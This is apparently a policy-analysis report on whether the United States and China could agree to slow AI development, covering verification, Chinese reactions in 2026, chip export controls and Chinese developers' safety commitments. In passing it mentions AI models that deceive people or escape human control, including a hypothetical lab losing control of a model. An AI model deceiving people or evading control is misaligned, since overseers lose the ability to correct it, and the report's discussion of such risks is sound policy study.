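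Amodo believes verification is possible but says the field is still building pilots. It has a commercial interest in such tools, though its caution about their progress runs against that interest. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat monitoring equipment and publishes the results, including failures. Scher and colleagues take a middle position and consider checks practical now, provided that inspectors have continuing physical access to the chips until tamper-resistant devices can replace some visits.

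Much of this dispute is about how much inspection the two governments would tolerate. If both admitted inspectors to their laboratories and large data centres, existing methods would probably catch a big violation at a declared site. If they allowed only monitoring devices that protected trade secrets, they would have to wait for better ones. Neither approach solves the problem of secret sites, which a low ceiling makes much worse.

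A first agreement could therefore limit only what inspectors can check reasonably well, such as new large data centres or training runs near the present frontier. It would slow AI less than MIRI's draft would, but a refusal would be harder to blame on inspections.

### What a refusal would mean

Because the United States and China disagree about what counts as equal restraint, a Chinese refusal of the freeze would be weak evidence of China's intentions, like its refusal of nuclear talks. China would probably reject terms it considered unequal, whatever it thought of restraint.

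The common ceiling of 40 units has the opposite problem, since it requires China to give up nothing in the first year. Suppose Washington puts the chance that Beijing is sincere at 30%. If a sincere government would accept 95% of the time and an insincere one 90%, acceptance would raise the estimate only to 31%, while refusal would lower it to 18%.

Washington could learn more by offering two kinds of limit at once and letting Beijing choose. One might be the equal yearly allowance of new compute, which other countries could check partly from outside. The other might be the 60-day wait, which requires inspectors inside laboratories. If Beijing accepted the allowance but rejected the wait, it would probably be objecting to the inspectors. If it rejected both and proposed nothing else, unfair terms would be a less convincing explanation for the refusal, though Beijing might still doubt that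 the United States would keep its side of the deal.

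## How China responded to American slowdown calls in 2026

In 2026 the heads of American AI companies called for slower development, and Chinese officials, state newspapers and senior scientists criticised them. Because the American government also opposed a slowdown, the Chinese criticism is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to an offer from Washington.

### The July letter and the September essay

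The two governments had agreed to talk about AI before these calls began. On May 19, after President Trump's visit to Beijing, China's Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that they would hold an intergovernmental dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that by July they were planning a first round before Xi's September trip to Washington. Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration wanted these talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). If they see a request for talks as weakness, they may see a unilateral slowdown the same way.

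The July letter from employees of AI companies asked nothing of China, so Beijing had nothing to accept or refuse.

In his September 12 essay, Amodei urged Washington to keep restricting chip sales to China and warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. The timing made a friendly answer from China less likely. A few days earlier, the FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy American models, including Anthropic's, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

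Chinese replies came within two days. On September 13 a Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. On September 14 Guo told reporters that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, and the commerce ministry made its charge of technological hegemony. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Singer describes this as a rejection of slowing down. That is a fair reading of the tone, but Guo did not say what China would do if America slowed down too.

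Only the two ministries spoke for the government. The Global Times is a Communist Party newspaper, so its articles show which arguments the party is willing to circulate, but neither the articles nor the scholars they quote commit Beijing to anything. On September 14 the newspaper accepted that AI is dangerous. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, listed safety risks that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed and argued that winning the race would not protect anyone from them. Xin Qiang, an America specialist at Fudan University, told the newspaper that Washington's preoccupation with China was pushing safety aside and that AI rules should not "lock in existing technological advantages".

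Two days later the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua predicted in Qi's article that no company would slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running".

### The summits in Washington and Shenzhen

Xi met Trump at the White House on September 24. He said that AI must stay under human control and that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). The account does not mention the pace of AI development.

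The governments then announced that they would continue their AI dialogue in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they had not settled what would count as an incident or what each side would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

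The American and Chinese accounts of the summit differed even in vocabulary. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Beijing's list of outcomes, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), uses "AI" throughout. An American claim that China agreed to something is therefore better evidence when a Chinese document confirms it.

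The most specific AI result reported from the November summit in Shenzhen came from an American official. Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, they extended the principle of the 2024 Lima statement beyond nuclear weapons. But neither government has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on guardrails and says the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it.

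In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). These remarks made China look keener on restraint than the United States, but Xi risked little by making his appeal to a president who had already refused.

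### Hong Kong, and the Chinese scientists who want limits

On November 30 Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman published essays saying their companies had slowed some of their work. Altman said OpenAI had done so "at a real competitive cost". Two days later, at a forum in Hong Kong, several of China's most senior AI experts rejected their calls for a slower pace. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) recounts the debate from a South China Morning Post report.

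Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount" and that "one concern or another" should not hold it back. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces, not a few chief executives, should determine the pace of development.

Ma had predicted in September that no American company would slow down. By December, two said they had slowed down, but Gao and Gong still objected. Doubt about American sincerity was therefore probably not the only obstacle, although a six-week delay at Anthropic may have been too short to change anyone's mind.

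Both men were open to some limits. Gao would restrict systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives. This overlaps with American worries about self-improving AI, which the panel agreed the industry was already dealing with. Gong suggested regulating AI like civil aviation, with strict safety requirements and freedom to innovate. Aviation regulators keep a new airliner out of service until it has passed their tests, but they do not slow down research. A Chinese official who took Gong's comparison seriously could accept a waiting period for new models while rejecting a "slowdown".

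Other prominent Chinese researchers have gone further. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. He has since said that nobody has a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the Hong Kong panel, warned there that companies might not know in advance when a model would break through the limits they had set.

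Someone can worry about AI and still oppose an American proposal, so opposition alone may not show a lack of concern. In April 2025 Xiao Qian of Tsinghua argued that the United States and China should rebuild trust in order to "address the existential risks of AI". Stan reported that in September 2026 Xiao was among the scholars who criticised Amodei's essay in the Global Times, pointing out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

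### Whether Washington offered anything to match

Trump's public position hardly changed that autumn. The day after Amodei's essay, he played down calls to slow AI, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that during the September summit he said he would "leave it exactly where it is" on regulating advanced AI, and that his trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the meeting had produced "no specific new AI developments". In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules.

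There is no public record of the American government offering China a mutual slowdown in 2026. American diplomats might have raised one in private, but they would have been contradicting their president. Amodei's essay contained no terms for Beijing to sign, so it was not an offer either. Leicht lists what American pacing would have required first, none of which was in place: a standard for the industry, a way to check compliance, and a government that wanted pacing and would remove the legal barriers to coordination.

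The two governments did discuss smaller measures. China agreed to a dialogue, to the incident channel and, if Bessent is right, to the principle on military AI. These agreements are weak evidence of sincerity because none required China to give up progress. But an American official who cites 2026 as evidence that "the Chinese won't pause" is relying on China's reaction to a company's essay.

### What Chinese leaders had said about losing control

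MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), compiled in July, collects several years of Chinese statements of concern about AI. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, compared AI to a "runaway wild horse" and told the Security Council that people must have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". At Davos in January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", a large, obvious danger that people ignore. In his July 2026 speech Xi said that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

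China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023. The leaders of CnAISDA, a Chinese AI safety institute founded in 2025, include Yi Zeng, Xue Lan and the computer scientist Andrew Yao. Yao has warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people".

A skeptic would answer that these are only words, and that MIRI, which campaigns for an international halt, chose the ones that supported its case. Many of them also served Chinese diplomacy. Premier Li Qiang's 2025 call for a global framework and Xi's 2026 speech both presented China as a leader in writing the world's rules for AI, which a government with no fear of AI would also have had good reason to do. Suppose a concerned government would make such statements 95% of the time and an unconcerned one 75%. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that Beijing was concerned should then raise that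 estimate only to 56%.

The statements are a little more informative than that for two reasons. The earlier ones predate the American slowdown calls, so Chinese leaders did not invent the concern in response to them. Chinese officials have also raised the subject at home as well as at international meetings. Shortly before Amodei's essay, the minister of state security published an article calling for faster work on "a system for preventing and managing AI security risks". The article was less useful for impressing foreigners, although a state security minister may worry more about threats to party rule than about AI escaping human control.

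None of the statements MIRI quotes from Chinese officials promises to slow development or to accept a limit on what Chinese laboratories may build. Zhang's remark about a stop button comes closest, but he did not say who would press it or when.

### Why Beijing did not offer to match a slowdown

At least six explanations fit the Chinese government's behaviour. For each one, the table gives a rough, invented estimate of how likely Beijing would be to make no public pledge of matching restraint. The first column of figures covers the case where only an American company has called for a slowdown, as happened in September. The second covers the case where the American president has made a fair offer and three months have passed.

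| Explanation | No pledge after a company's call | No pledge after a fair government offer | Later behaviour that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concern about the risk | 99% | 95% | Regulators ignore dangerous behaviour in Chinese models |
| Concern without trust | 98% | 75% | Stricter rules at home, and demands for guarantees abroad |
| Wrong messenger | 98% | 40% | Serious questions once a president makes the proposal |
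| Unacceptable terms | 97% | 35% | A counteroffer |
| Slow decisions | 99% | 90% | Requests for detail, then a late answer |
| Private talks | 95% | 65% | A sudden joint statement |

Suppose an observer starts by considering the six explanations equally likely, at about 17% each. Beijing did not offer a matching slowdown after Amodei's essay, but that leaves the first explanation at 17% because it was equally likely under all six. If Beijing went three months without matching a fair presidential offer, the first explanation would rise to 24%, but slow decision-making would be almost as likely, at 23%. Several explanations may also be true at once, which makes them even harder to separate.

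Of the six, a complete lack of concern fits the rest of the record worst. It would mean that Xi, several ministers and a state newspaper had all described a danger that the leadership did not believe in. That is possible, but the leadership could also believe in the danger and worry more about falling behind the United States. Singer expects Beijing's position to change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. If such signs appeared and regulators did nothing, the case that Beijing is indifferent would be much stronger.

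The evidence for distrust is more direct. Ma spoke of companies that want others to slow down while they keep running, which is the cheating a worried government would fear. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that Beijing would ask what cooperation on safety could look like while Washington restricted China's access to computing power.

Who made the proposal probably mattered too, though perhaps less than one might expect. The commerce ministry treated the essay as proof of what the United States was trying to do, when it could have dismissed it as one businessman's opinion. A similar proposal from the White House might have met the same suspicion, at least if it also asked for tighter limits on China.

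There is good evidence that the terms were unacceptable to China. After the September summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that fairness between the two countries includes "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage" and that reciprocity means addressing each side's concerns on an equal basis, according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Amodei's plan fails the fairness standard because he wanted American companies to slow down only as far as their lead allowed. Washington could learn more about China's intentions by making an offer that meets both standards. If Beijing also refused that offer and made no counteroffer, it could no longer convincingly blame the terms.

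Slow decision-making is hard to rule out as an explanation because so little time has passed. The governments agreed on a dialogue in May and took four months to agree on an incident channel in September, and the Lima statement took more than a year. Less than three months passed between Amodei's essay and the Hong Kong forum. Guo's quick reply is consistent with this explanation, since a spokesman can criticise an essay before the leadership has made a decision about a slowdown.

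Secret talks about a slowdown are the least likely of the six explanations, mainly because Trump did not want a slowdown. Officials did talk in private, but Berkowitz reports that Bessent concentrated on the incident channel when he met Chinese counterparts the weekend before the September summit.

### Safety work that needs no answer

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, proposes a way to proceed without an offer. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026), he argues that binding agreements are probably unachievable for now and recommends "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks of its own AI for its own security, whatever the other did. They would meet to compare methods, such as ways of testing whether a model can help design a new pathogen or evade human control.

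Some of that knowledge could help a rival build more capable models. Sheehan would share techniques that add far more safety than capability, for example, one that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. Nobody can measure safety or capability that precisely, so officials would have to use judgment. He also thinks Americans could learn from China's system of registering and testing models. The system began as a way to control information online and now covers companion chatbots and, increasingly, AI agents.

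Sheehan does not ask either side to trust the other. The Americans should not simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk "very seriously", but a long technical conversation often shows whether the other side has worked on the problem, because detailed knowledge is harder to fake than concern. At the 2024 talks in Geneva, China sent diplomats who wanted an end to export controls. If it now sent engineers who could explain how they test for loss of control and where their tests fail, that would be good evidence that some Chinese institutions are concerned about the risk. It would be weaker evidence about the leadership, which might send excellent engineers but ignore their advice.

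The table compares Sheehan's proposal with two other measures that China could take up without formally answering an American offer.

| Measure | What the United States risks | What Chinese conduct could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Technical exchanges on safety | Some leakage of useful methods | Whether Chinese experts have worked on the risk |
| Publishing research on control and alignment | Little | Whether Chinese laboratories do such work |
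| Reporting incidents through the new channel | Embarrassment, and some secrets | Whether Beijing discloses what it could have hidden |

The incident channel is potentially the best test of sincerity. Suppose a Chinese laboratory briefly lost control of a model and no foreigner knew. A sincere government might have a 50% chance of reporting this, and an insincere one a 10% chance. A report would raise Washington's estimate that Beijing was sincere from 30% to 68%. Washington would learn almost nothing from silence, because there might have been no incident to report. Beijing could also report only minor accidents, so the two governments would first have to agree on which incidents to disclose.

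None of these measures slows AI down. Sheehan accepts that they may not be enough and treats a binding agreement as a bonus. Better testing would not replace the extra time that Amodei and others think safety research needs. The exchanges could still make a later offer easier to judge, since American officials would know more about which risks their Chinese counterparts understood. Sheehan would keep chips out of the discussion, and would walk away if Chinese officials came only to trade safety promises for access to chips.

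## How US chip export controls affect Chinese readings of an offer

American officials can leave chips out of a discussion of AI safety, as Sheehan recommends, but they can't stop the Chinese side from thinking about them. Chinese officials and scholars often judge what Washington says about AI risk by how it treats China's access to chips. Beijing might therefore refuse an offer made a week after Washington tightened export controls and accept the same offer a week after Washington relaxed them, even if Beijing's view of AI risk hadn't changed.

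### What China has lost and regained

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review essay critical of the policy, says the administration then revised the performance limits and blacklisted many more Chinese companies. The American chip designer Nvidia made a weaker chip for China, the H20, that stayed within the limits, but the Trump administration banned its export to China in April 2025.

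Trump soon began to relax the controls. RANE (2025), a risk analysis firm, reported that in August 2025 the government agreed to license sales of the H20 and a similar AMD chip in return for 15% of the revenue. After a summit with Xi that year, Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much more powerful Nvidia chip. In January 2026 the government began to consider applications one by one, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). By May it had reportedly allowed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes export records that mark these and other licences "Approved, not shipped".

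Most of the H200 chips never reached mainland China. Beijing restricted imports because it wanted to depend less on American technology, so in November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. By Epoch AI's estimates, they would have added roughly 30% to the compute China had at the end of 2025. Several large Chinese internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each. Nvidia then stopped shipping the chips and did not explain why.

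In mid-November Washington tightened the controls again with a rule from the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), that restricts remote access to American chips, which Chinese companies had been renting abroad. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). They also need a licence for most shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Over the year, Washington let China buy chips that Beijing mostly kept out, but made it harder for Chinese companies to use the chips they were already renting.

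### The protest in Geneva

At the Geneva talks on May 14, 2024, US and Chinese officials explained how they saw the risks of AI and what they were doing about them. The Chinese delegation also protested against American "restrictions and suppression" in AI, according to Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). Earlier that month, Reuters had reported that the US government was considering limits on China's access to the most advanced AI models as well as chips.

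*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) blames the drift into trade on the mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political officials. That is only partly true, because China also sent people from its science and industry ministries and from the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. The American delegation included the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, so it was an appropriate audience for the Chinese officials' complaints.

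The newsletter Geopolitechs, whose author has taken part in several discussions between Chinese and foreign experts, offers a better explanation. China's delegation was under the Foreign Ministry's department for North America, although the ministry's arms control department handles international negotiations on AI. This suggests that Beijing treated the talks mainly as part of its relationship with Washington. The American side raised its own grievance about China's "misuse of AI".

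The American experts came wanting to know whether China took existential risks seriously, while most of the Chinese experts were more concerned about their country's right to develop AI and how far the export controls would go. Many of them also had little confidence in American regulation, because Congress had passed no AI law and the White House relied largely on voluntary commitments. An American could easily have mistaken these concerns for indifference to the risks.

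The Cairo Review essay goes further and argues that American policy has blocked progress toward an international safety regime, which overstates the case. Biden and Xi issued the Lima statement six months after Geneva, and the two governments agreed on an incident channel in 2026, while controls were in force. But none of these measures required China to limit its AI development, and the controls may matter more for an agreement that does.

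### Chips as a test of American sincerity

Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) calls chips the "most practically consequential and readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in talks on AI. Outsiders can count licences and deliveries but can't observe whether an American official really fears AI.

By this standard, the H200 approvals were a poor signal. Washington had reason to approve the sales whatever it thought of China, because Nvidia stood to regain a market and the American government would collect a share of the proceeds. The Fudan analysis describes the approvals as a compromise between wanting Chinese customers and wanting to deny China a reliable supply. It also objects to the requirement that the chips pass through the United States for testing. This raised fears of tampering, and accepting it could amount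 to recognising Washington's authority over the supply chain.

Beijing had complained about chip controls for years, yet it mostly turned down the relaxation when it came. Trump said in May that the Chinese had not approved purchases "because they chose not to" and wanted to develop their own chips. The market supports his explanation, since Chinese companies supplied more than 41% of the AI accelerator chips shipped in China in 2025, and the government had an industry to protect. Turning down the chips is still consistent with having objected to the controls, because Beijing could want them lifted and also refuse to depend on a supplier who might impose them again. It could refuse an AI slowdown for much the same reason.

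### Did Chinese language change with the controls?

The relaxation and the November reversal make a rough natural experiment. If the controls determined how Beijing talked about AI cooperation, its language should have warmed after January and cooled after mid-November.

China did become more willing to discuss AI with the United States. The Geneva talks had no second round in 2025, but in May 2026 China agreed to a new dialogue, and its Foreign Ministry said the two countries should work together on the development and governance of AI. Nvidia still had not delivered any H200s to Chinese firms when the Fudan analysis appeared on May 25, so if relaxing the export controls helped, it did so as a gesture or a promise.

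Nobody can separate the effect of the chip licences from other changes that had happened by then. Trump's administration had not put a second round of talks on the agenda in 2025, but by 2026 it wanted to talk. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the renewed interest to April 7, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Trump was also making the first visit to China by an American president in nine years, and both governments wanted it to produce a visible result.

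The November reversal is easier to interpret because it was more abrupt. On November 17 the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the new rule "typical economic coercion" and said it ran counter to understandings between the two sides, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's account of that meeting nevertheless promised more cooperation on AI, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026).

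Beijing's language about the controls became harsher while its language about AI cooperation stayed friendly, much as in Geneva. This offers some comfort to Americans who fear that any new control will end the talks, but it also makes the friendly language less informative about Beijing's intentions. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told China Money Network that Beijing needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls" and saw its relationship with Trump as the best way to do it. The trade truce was also due for renewal by January 10, which gave Beijing another reason to sound cooperative.

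Three days is too short to judge a new rule's effect. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open. Beijing might still respond by sending less senior officials to the AI dialogue or disclosing less through the incident channel.

### Copied models and China's own export controls

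The United States also has a grievance against China. In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, and American security agencies made similar accusations in September. Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

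These accusations may lead Americans to expect China to cheat on a slowdown. But a company that copies a model usually violates another company's terms of service. Beijing has not promised to prevent this, so the copying is weak evidence of whether it would keep a promise. It would be more worrying if China signed an agreement banning distillation and then let it continue.

China has begun to restrict exports too. On October 16 it published a draft list of 23 AI technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website or app. The draft would also exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay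 freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

An American who sees the draft list as retaliation could point to its timing, a month after the distillation accusations. A Chinese official could answer that Washington also says its controls protect security. Both could be right about the other's motives, since a government can fear misuse and want an advantage at the same time. The list could also help an agreement, because a licensing system might give Beijing a legal way to stop a company from releasing the weights of a dangerous model. If regulators used it to block a commercially valuable release on safety grounds, that would be good evidence of concern about the risks.

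### Keeping the controls, or keeping them off the agenda

Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, argues in *2028* (2026) that democracies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if Washington closed the loopholes and stopped distillation. A thirty-day American wait would use up 4% to 8% of such a lead, compared with about 17% of a six-month one. Tighter controls would therefore make it much easier for the United States to take a first step. Jake Sullivan, who oversaw many of the US chip controls under Biden, said in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) that strong chip controls "should not be up for negotiation".

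Anthropic also expects safety talks with China to go best when the American lead is large. Past talks offer little support for this. American models were probably further ahead in May 2024 than in 2026, but the Geneva talks produced nothing concrete, while the 2026 talks led to an incident channel. Chinese scholars also pay attention to who makes a proposal. Anthropic published the paper on May 14, during Trump's visit to Beijing, and the Fudan analysis cites it as an example of American pressure to tighten controls.

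The controls might also do less than Anthropic hopes. *Recursive Self-Denial*, by the American research firm Rhodium Group, compares strict enforcement with a more transactional policy that would let Chinese companies rent compute from American cloud providers. If China's chip industry grows slowly, the United States would have 17 times as much compute as Chinese firms in 2030 under strict enforcement, and five times as much under the transactional policy. If the industry grows quickly, the United States would have five times as much under strict enforcement and three times as much under the transactional policy. The value of the controls, and how much China would concede to escape them, therefore depend heavily on how quickly its chip industry grows.

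MacCarthy and Schonander adopt Sheehan's idea of work in parallel and would keep export controls out of the safety talks. They also argue that Washington should not use the talks to restrain Chinese AI, for example by pressing China to abandon open-source models. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who wants tighter export controls, agrees that the talks should not cover them, though he hopes for modest limits on AI in both countries.

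This separation makes Chinese participation easier to interpret. If Beijing sends good engineers when no chips are on offer, it isn't doing so to get chips, although it may still hope to improve relations. But the separation works less well for a slowdown. A ceiling on training limits what a country can do with its chips, so negotiators would have to discuss how many each side has and may acquire. Beijing would be unlikely to accept a common ceiling of 40 units if export controls limited it to 15.

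### Trading the controls, or threatening to tighten them

Washington could instead offer chips in exchange for restraint. MacCarthy and Schonander mention but reject one version, in which China would get more powerful chips for constraining its open-source models. Beijing might accept only to get the chips, and Washington would have trouble undoing the deal, since China could resume a paused training run on the chips it had received.

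Rented compute would limit that loss, because an American cloud company could cut off a Chinese customer as soon as inspectors found cheating. Beijing would see that ability to cut off access as a threat, and would value the concession less because Washington could easily take it back. The Fudan analysis says China is unlikely to build critical computing infrastructure on foreign supply chains it considers unstable or beyond its control.

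Goldstein and Salib would use pressure instead. Washington would drop its threat to throttle China's AI progress in return for a mutual slowdown. A weaker country that refuses an ordinary conditional pledge loses only the opportunity, but refusing this "trade throttling" would also leave it facing the threat. That pressure gives sincere and insincere governments the same new reason to accept.

The table uses invented matching rates to show how the policy accompanying an offer could change what Washington learns from Beijing's answer. As before, Washington starts by estimating a 30% chance that Beijing is sincere.

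| Circumstances of the offer | Sincere government matches | Insincere government matches | Estimate after a match | Estimate after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls stay as they are | 60% | 20% | 56% | 18% |
| New controls just before the offer | 30% | 15% | 46% | 26% |
| More chips in return for a match | 80% | 70% | 33% | 22% |
| Tighter controls after a refusal | 85% | 65% | 36% | 16% |

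Both the chips and the threat make China more likely to match US restraint, but they also make a match much less informative about China's intentions. That loss of information would matter less to a president who mainly wanted a slowdown and had inspectors to enforce it.

A threat also works only if Beijing believes that accepting the offer will spare it the penalty. The November rule makes that harder to believe, since both Chinese ministries said it broke understandings between the two presidents. The rule also reduced Washington's leverage, because Washington can't threaten to close a loophole it has already closed, though it could offer to reopen it. Rhodium expects American policy to keep wavering between enforcement and deals, which would weaken both threats and promises. China can also retaliate. It had suspended a ban on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony,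 which American manufacturers need, and the suspension was due to expire in late November.

If Washington wanted an informative answer, it could announce that it would not tighten or relax the chip rules during the three months an offer stayed open. Beijing then couldn't blame a refusal on new controls or accept the offer just to avoid them. The freeze would have to cover deliveries as well as rules, or Chinese companies could use the three months to bring in the chips awaiting delivery in Hong Kong. The Treasury, the Commerce Department and the White House would also have to agree on chip policy for that period.

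## What Chinese developers' safety commitments show

Chinese AI companies began making public safety promises in 2024, well before the American calls for a slowdown. Some closely resemble promises that Western companies had made a few months earlier. This could show that China reciprocates restraint, depending on what the companies promised, whether they kept their word and why they acted.

### Who signed what

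In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul held by the British and South Korean governments, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. The only Chinese signatory was Zhipu, a start-up now known as Z.ai. The organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) suggests their absence did not necessarily mean a lack of interest. Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined in February 2025, according to MLex (2025).

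By then, much of the Chinese industry had signed a domestic equivalent. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, agreed to the safety commitments of China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI also signed them. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, was not among the first signatories of either text.

In July 2025 CnAISDA, the Chinese AI safety institute, issued an expanded version of the commitments. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, found that it put slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and frontier risks, and noted that DeepSeek was missing from this second round. A reader commented below the article that this was misleading, because the new text was a plan for future work that companies had not yet signed, and DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how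 they were carrying out the first commitments. If so, DeepSeek's absence is weak evidence about its interest in safety.

The main updates of 2026 came from individual companies. DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its own risk policy on December 3.

### What the texts require

The table compares the two joint commitments with DeepSeek's policy. AGORA reproduces the commitments in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) and *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), and ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes DeepSeek's policy.

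| | Seoul, May 2024 | Chinese alliance, December 2024 | DeepSeek, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, with examples | Set "realistic safety risk baselines" | Red lines in four areas, which experts judge without fixed numerical limits |
| Testing | Assess risks before release and, as appropriate, before and during training | Have experts attack models before each release or update to find weaknesses | Test models without the safety filters of DeepSeek's own service before publishing weights |
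| Disclosure | Publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025 | Tell the public about a model's abilities, limitations and risks | A statement with each model, but no promise to publish the full analysis |
| Stopping | Do not develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the thresholds | No promise | Do not publish weights if the remaining risk is unacceptable |

Only the Seoul signatories promised to stop developing a model as well as to withhold its release, which is the closest commitment to a slowdown in any of these texts. But each company sets its own threshold, and a company that sets a high enough one can keep the promise without ever stopping development. Signatories may also change their approach if they publicly explain why.

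The Chinese alliance's text is stronger than the Seoul text on data and infrastructure security, and only the Chinese text mentions open-source releases. Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it was embracing AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. The 2025 version did not add a promise to stop. It gave frontier risks more space but moved away from loss of control, replacing a reference to "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents with one to misuse in high-risk settings.

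DeepSeek's policy explicitly covers loss of control, along with cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, and harmful manipulation. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and the best closed ones. A model weaker than the strongest open one can go through the standard procedure. One that matches or beats it needs a red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval from an ethics committee. If the model also reaches the level of the best closed models, DeepSeek may publish its weights only with documented evidence of a safety margin, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains.

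The thresholds for these tiers shift as DeepSeek's rivals release more capable models. Suppose a new DeepSeek model scores 80 on a hacking test, while the best open model scores 75 and the best closed one 85. DeepSeek needs the committee's approval to release it. If another company then publishes an open model that scores 82, DeepSeek can release the same model under the standard procedure, although it is no less dangerous than before.

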